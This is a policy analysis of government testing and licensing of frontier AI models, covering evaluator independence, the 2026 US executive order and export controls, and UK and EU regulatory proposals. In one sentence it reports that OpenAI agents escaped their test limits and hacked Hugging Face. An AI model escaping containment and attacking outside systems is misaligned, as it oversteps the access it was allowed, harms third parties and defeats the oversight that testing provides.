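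A company can also want competent testers for the same reasons the public does. Outside scrutiny finds flaws, and one expert office is easier to deal with than several without expertise. Evidence of capture would be a company's wording appearing in the centre's standards, or the centre dropping a test after a company complained about it. The events of June suggest that OpenAI did not control the centre, since the company's call for a stronger body was followed by an order that weakened the centre.

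Companies may have little need to capture a tester whose advice is not binding. Transformer describes the June restrictions on Anthropic's models as the result of a struggle among people with access to the president, including several business leaders. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests" among the reasons to distrust its oversight of AI. If industry exerts influence through the White House, bringing the centre closer to the president could expose its staff to more of that influence, even if all of them are impartial.

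### Who controls the test

The second November paper, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), sets three conditions for an evaluator to count as independent. Evaluators must be able to choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence. They must be able to run and repeat the tests. Their institution must also last long enough for them to keep doing so.

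Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the money, computing power, data and model access it needs. They searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, assessed 47 of more than 200 candidate sources, and kept twelve projects. Three researchers coded each project separately and then settled their disagreements. Evaluators who designed a study but did not fully control its infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. Only two projects achieved high independence, a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda and a South African study called SAfriSenti. In each, the evaluators controlled both design and infrastructure.

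Adan and colleagues count the ability to run tests as part of independence, so the result is partly true by definition, as they acknowledge. Twelve projects are also too few for statistical conclusions. But the comparison shows that an evaluator can have credit, co-authorship and a say in the questions and still depend on somebody else.

Adan and colleagues then looked for the same division among governments. They coded the role that each of the ten members of the international network of institutes played in its three published joint tests, held between November 2024 and July 2025. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running models in any test, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation. In the third test, Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institutes ran those tasks and scored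 them with their own tools. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The published records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose their smaller roles or had to accept them.

Britain and the United States were among the leaders of these exercises, so they look strong by this measure, though less so for closed models. Adan and colleagues count infrastructure as the evaluator's own only if no provider can withdraw it at will, and a developer can withdraw a closed model from either the British institute or the US centre. Z.ai could not have stopped the US centre's test of GLM-5.2, because the model is open-weight and the centre downloaded it and ran it on its own cloud-based servers.

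Their definition of independence also includes freedom from pressure by whoever pays for the testing, which for a government institute is the government. The UK institute also depends on government funding, but it has been able to publish criticism of the models it tests. The American centre has skilled staff and has had access to models before release, but it depends on officials who can replace its director and have reportedly told it what not to publish.

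## Making testing compulsory: American release controls and British proposals

Proposals for compulsory testing are older than the institutes. In July 2023, four months before Britain and the United States founded theirs, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, an influential case for government powers over the most capable models. Jade Leung, now at the UK institute, was among the lead authors. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that models spread quickly through theft, copying or open publication. It expressed doubt that companies would regulate themselves well enough, and called for governments to set and enforce safety standards and make developers register and report. The strongest enforcement option it considered was requiring a licence to release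 a model, and possibly to train one.

They also warned that licensing might shelter large companies from smaller rivals, slow useful innovation or give officials a power they could abuse. It would need safety standards that did not yet exist.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell examined the popular comparison between AI regulation and the work of the Food and Drug Administration, the American medicines regulator. Under what they call approval regulation, a company must run experiments to a minimum standard before the government will license its product. A drug has a fixed formula, they argued, but developers keep updating a model and other firms build on it, so it is hard to say what the licence would cover. The harms are also too uncertain to assign reliable probabilities, and they may fall on people who never used the model. They did not reject approval regulation, but thought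 governments should first learn from other kinds of rules and from better tests.

Anthropic's September 2026 launch shows why it is hard to define the product that a licence would cover. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards and customers. A licence for the weights would have treated them as one product. If each version needed its own licence, a regulator might have to reassess a model whenever its developer adjusted a filter.

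### Voluntary vetting and the June order

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration was considering a "review system" that would give the government first access to models with strong cyber skills. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Ball, a former White House adviser, and Frazier, a legal scholar, doubted that the president had the legal authority to impose one. The most likely legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president give defence contracts priority, pay for critical materials and gather information from industry. Ball and Frazier thought the information-gathering power was meant for finding weak points in supply chains and did not fit forcing the handover of an AI model.

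Ball and Frazier instead proposed a voluntary testing window, in which developers would give the US centre a model two or three weeks before general release. If the centre found a serious cyber threat, it would alert the federal cyber-defence agency, CISA, which could draw on an existing fund to help public bodies and companies protect their systems. The government would have time to prepare for a launch but could not stop it. Ball and Frazier expected developers to agree, partly because they would not want to be blamed for a cyber-attack after skipping a test, and partly because cooperation would make a compulsory scheme less likely.

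Trump's executive order of 2 June resembled their plan. He had put off signing it in May, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* noted that the administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped them. An earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days' access, which the final order cut to 30.

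According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a developer may ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, and the public may wait longer. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, rather than the US centre, were to use a classified process to develop the benchmarks for deciding which models qualify.

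### Export controls and the GPT-5.6 launch

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls were aimed at foreign users but forced Anthropic to remove the models from public access, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress article by Adam Conner, the think-tank's vice president for technology policy.

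OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On 26 June it instead gave the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had requested the limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order required, but did not publish it. The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, which are the hardest to withdraw once they are public.

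### Is it de facto licensing?

Conner argues that these steps together created a licensing regime, though none did so alone. In his view, the president now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who sees it early and when the public can use it. Other developers saw what happened to Anthropic, so they can't treat a government request as optional. Conner's employer generally sides with the Democrats, but some of Trump's usual allies share the worry. Ball himself called the June order a mistake that prepared the ground for licensing, and objected to the secrecy of the process.

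The text of the order seems to contradict Conner. The White House declares in it that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and the section on frontier models states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, went further and said that the order expressly forbids a licensing regime. But the disclaimer covers only the frontier-model section, and it does not stop officials from using other laws to keep a model off the market, as the Commerce Department did with export controls.

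Sacks also said that the review would cover only models with a major jump in cyber abilities, and that the shorter window would let companies comply without delaying their releases. GPT-5.6 does not fit the second claim well, because OpenAI held back its general launch at the government's request. Sacks described a narrower policy than the official who told Politico in September that American testing came first for "every new frontier model".

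Conner's account has weaknesses too. He writes of an administration "punishing companies for not complying with its requests", but the export controls came before the framework existed, and the US centre appears to have tested at least one of the two Anthropic models days earlier. There is no good evidence that Anthropic was uncooperative about testing. OpenAI has not said that it agreed to the preview for fear of the same treatment, though that is a reasonable guess. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

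The term "de facto licensing" fits the GPT-5.6 case well, because OpenAI waited for an approval that no law required. The evidence for a permanent regime covering every frontier model is weaker, consisting mainly of one delayed launch, one use of export controls and a framework that outsiders can't read. A clearer test would be whether a company could launch a covered model over the government's objection without penalty.

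Ball and Frazier asked whether the president could force a company to submit a model for review. Their legal argument still holds, but it matters less than it seemed to in May, because the government could influence a launch without that power by threatening the company's ability to sell the model.

### What licensing by law would add

Under a proper licensing law, a developer would know in advance what tests its model had to pass. The American benchmarks are classified, and Ball pointed out that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers may not know whether the model they are training is covered. Neil Chilson, an analyst who welcomed the cut to 30 days, noted that the order sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model qualifies. It also sets none for the government's advice on which partners may have the model once the 30 days end, so the whole process could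 take longer than 30 days.

A licensing authority would normally have to give reasons for a refusal, and a court could review them. A company that agrees to an informal request has no refusal to challenge. Imposing export controls is a formal decision, but the main American statute on them, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court. Constitutional claims remain possible, but they are slow and hard to win, and a delay of even a few weeks sets a company back when rivals release new models every month or two.

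These omissions also make favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines a president who approves one company's model and holds back a competitor's because his family has invested in the first. He offers no evidence that this has happened. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, so people had reason to ask whether the June controls were purely about safety. Publishing the criteria and reasons would have helped Anthropic, and would have let officials show that their case was sound, if it was.

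Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Others want compulsory review before release. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would require the Energy Department to review advanced models. Hawley supported the June order but told Roll Call that he "would go farther".

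### British proposals for a regulator

Britain has detailed public proposals for compulsory testing but has so far passed none into law. On 13 July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated AI regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identified harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the group's argument that the UK institute has world-class technical skills but relies on companies' cooperation and has no connection to a body that can act on its findings. The proposal goes beyond a right of access, which would have helped the UK institute examine Mythos 5.1 but would not have obliged anyone to respond to what it found.

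The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in November, warning that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". Such disagreements are the hardest case for a voluntary system, because the company's own assessment prevails. The committee made recommendations on ten gaps in British law.

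One of the ten is the lack of independent verification. Outsiders often can't check the claims in a company's safety report, and British law does not require the company to let them. The committee also wanted evidence of safety before release and stronger safeguards for "irreversible release". This is a particular problem with open-weight models, because a regulator can order a company to switch off a service but can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

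Alongside a regulator, the committee suggests combining targeted rules with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. A general duty would suit a fast-moving technology because Parliament would not have to name every danger in advance. But it would leave companies less certain about what the law required, at least until the government decided how much risk was acceptable.

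### The government's answer

Ministers have been reluctant to introduce a law specifically on frontier AI. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Later that month, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, and promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

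Narayan then told the Labour Party conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because the country lacked the infrastructure to build it and British copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. In any case, copyright law does not help the UK institute test a model that an American company has trained in America.

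The government's tone changed on 30 November, when Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction. He had just received a letter from the UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell. Self (2026) reported in *Burnham* that they knew of no reliable evidence that today's safety methods would still work on far more powerful models. They were highly uncertain how fast progress would be, but warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

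If they are right, testing just before release could come too late. A company may use a powerful model internally to build the next one months before any customer sees it. The ten gaps the committee listed include weak controls on this internal use and on training. The American review window does not fill that gap, because it is tied to the model's release to outsiders.

Burnham responded with four international "guardrails", covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI from bad actors. He also created a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services, but no frontier AI bill. It offers companies the UK institute's help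 with independent evaluation, but they can still decline it.

In the transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister suggested that independent experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", but he did not say whether companies would have to admit them. The most concrete move towards compulsion is still the government's amendment to the cyber security bill. Its inspection and testing powers could give the UK institute's work some legal backing, but a power to order tests does not in itself include a power to delay a launch.

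### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Office already has several of the powers that the British proposals call for. The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, appoint outside experts and ask for access to a model, including its source code. The European Commission, which includes the Office, can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw the model from the market. A developer that refuses faces a fine, which the EU's highest court can review.

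The EU provides much of what the American arrangement lacks, since its rules are public and companies can contest decisions. But the Act does not require an official test before every launch. The regulator proposed by the Ada Lovelace Institute would be stronger in that respect, because it could set conditions for release. The EU's rules have also been enforced for only four months, which is too short a time to show whether the Commission would force a major American model off the European market.

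### Reaching American companies

The business committee observed that firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". A British regulator could still set conditions for selling them in Britain. The EU already does this through its AI Act, which covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

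That approach would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to organisations in the United States. Britain can't make testing a condition of sale for a model that isn't sold there. Parliament could instead place legal duties on companies with British offices, which include Anthropic and OpenAI, but a company might then move staff elsewhere. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be easier to regulate.

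The threat of exclusion from the market is also weaker in Britain than in the EU, because the British market is smaller. A company might accept a late launch in Britain, and British customers would bear much of the harm. If the American government forbade a company to share a model that British law required it to submit, the company would probably obey the American government. MLex reported that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had concluded from the American restrictions that even an ally could cut Britain off from critical technology. An agreement between the two governments may therefore secure more access to unreleased American models than a British statute could, though a statute would give British negotiators something to bargain with.

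### Tester and enforcer

Giving the UK institute enforcement powers would be quick, since it already has the staff and the tests. But engineers who now explain a weak safeguard to its scientists would know that it might fine their employer. The institute is also part of the government, so if it could block a release, companies might suspect that the decision was political, as they may in Washington.

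The obvious alternative is to leave testing with the institute and give enforcement to a regulator at arm's length from ministers. But companies will not stay very candid with the institute if it passes every finding straight to the regulator. NASA's reporting scheme for pilots works because NASA removes their names and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. The institute could not promise similar protection to a company whose model helps people make a pathogen.

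A law could require the institute to give the regulator the results of compulsory pre-release tests and report any severe danger found by other means. Early research with a company, such as work on a half-finished safeguard, could stay confidential. The regulator would still need enough technical staff to question the institute's findings, and both bodies would be recruiting from the same small pool of experts.
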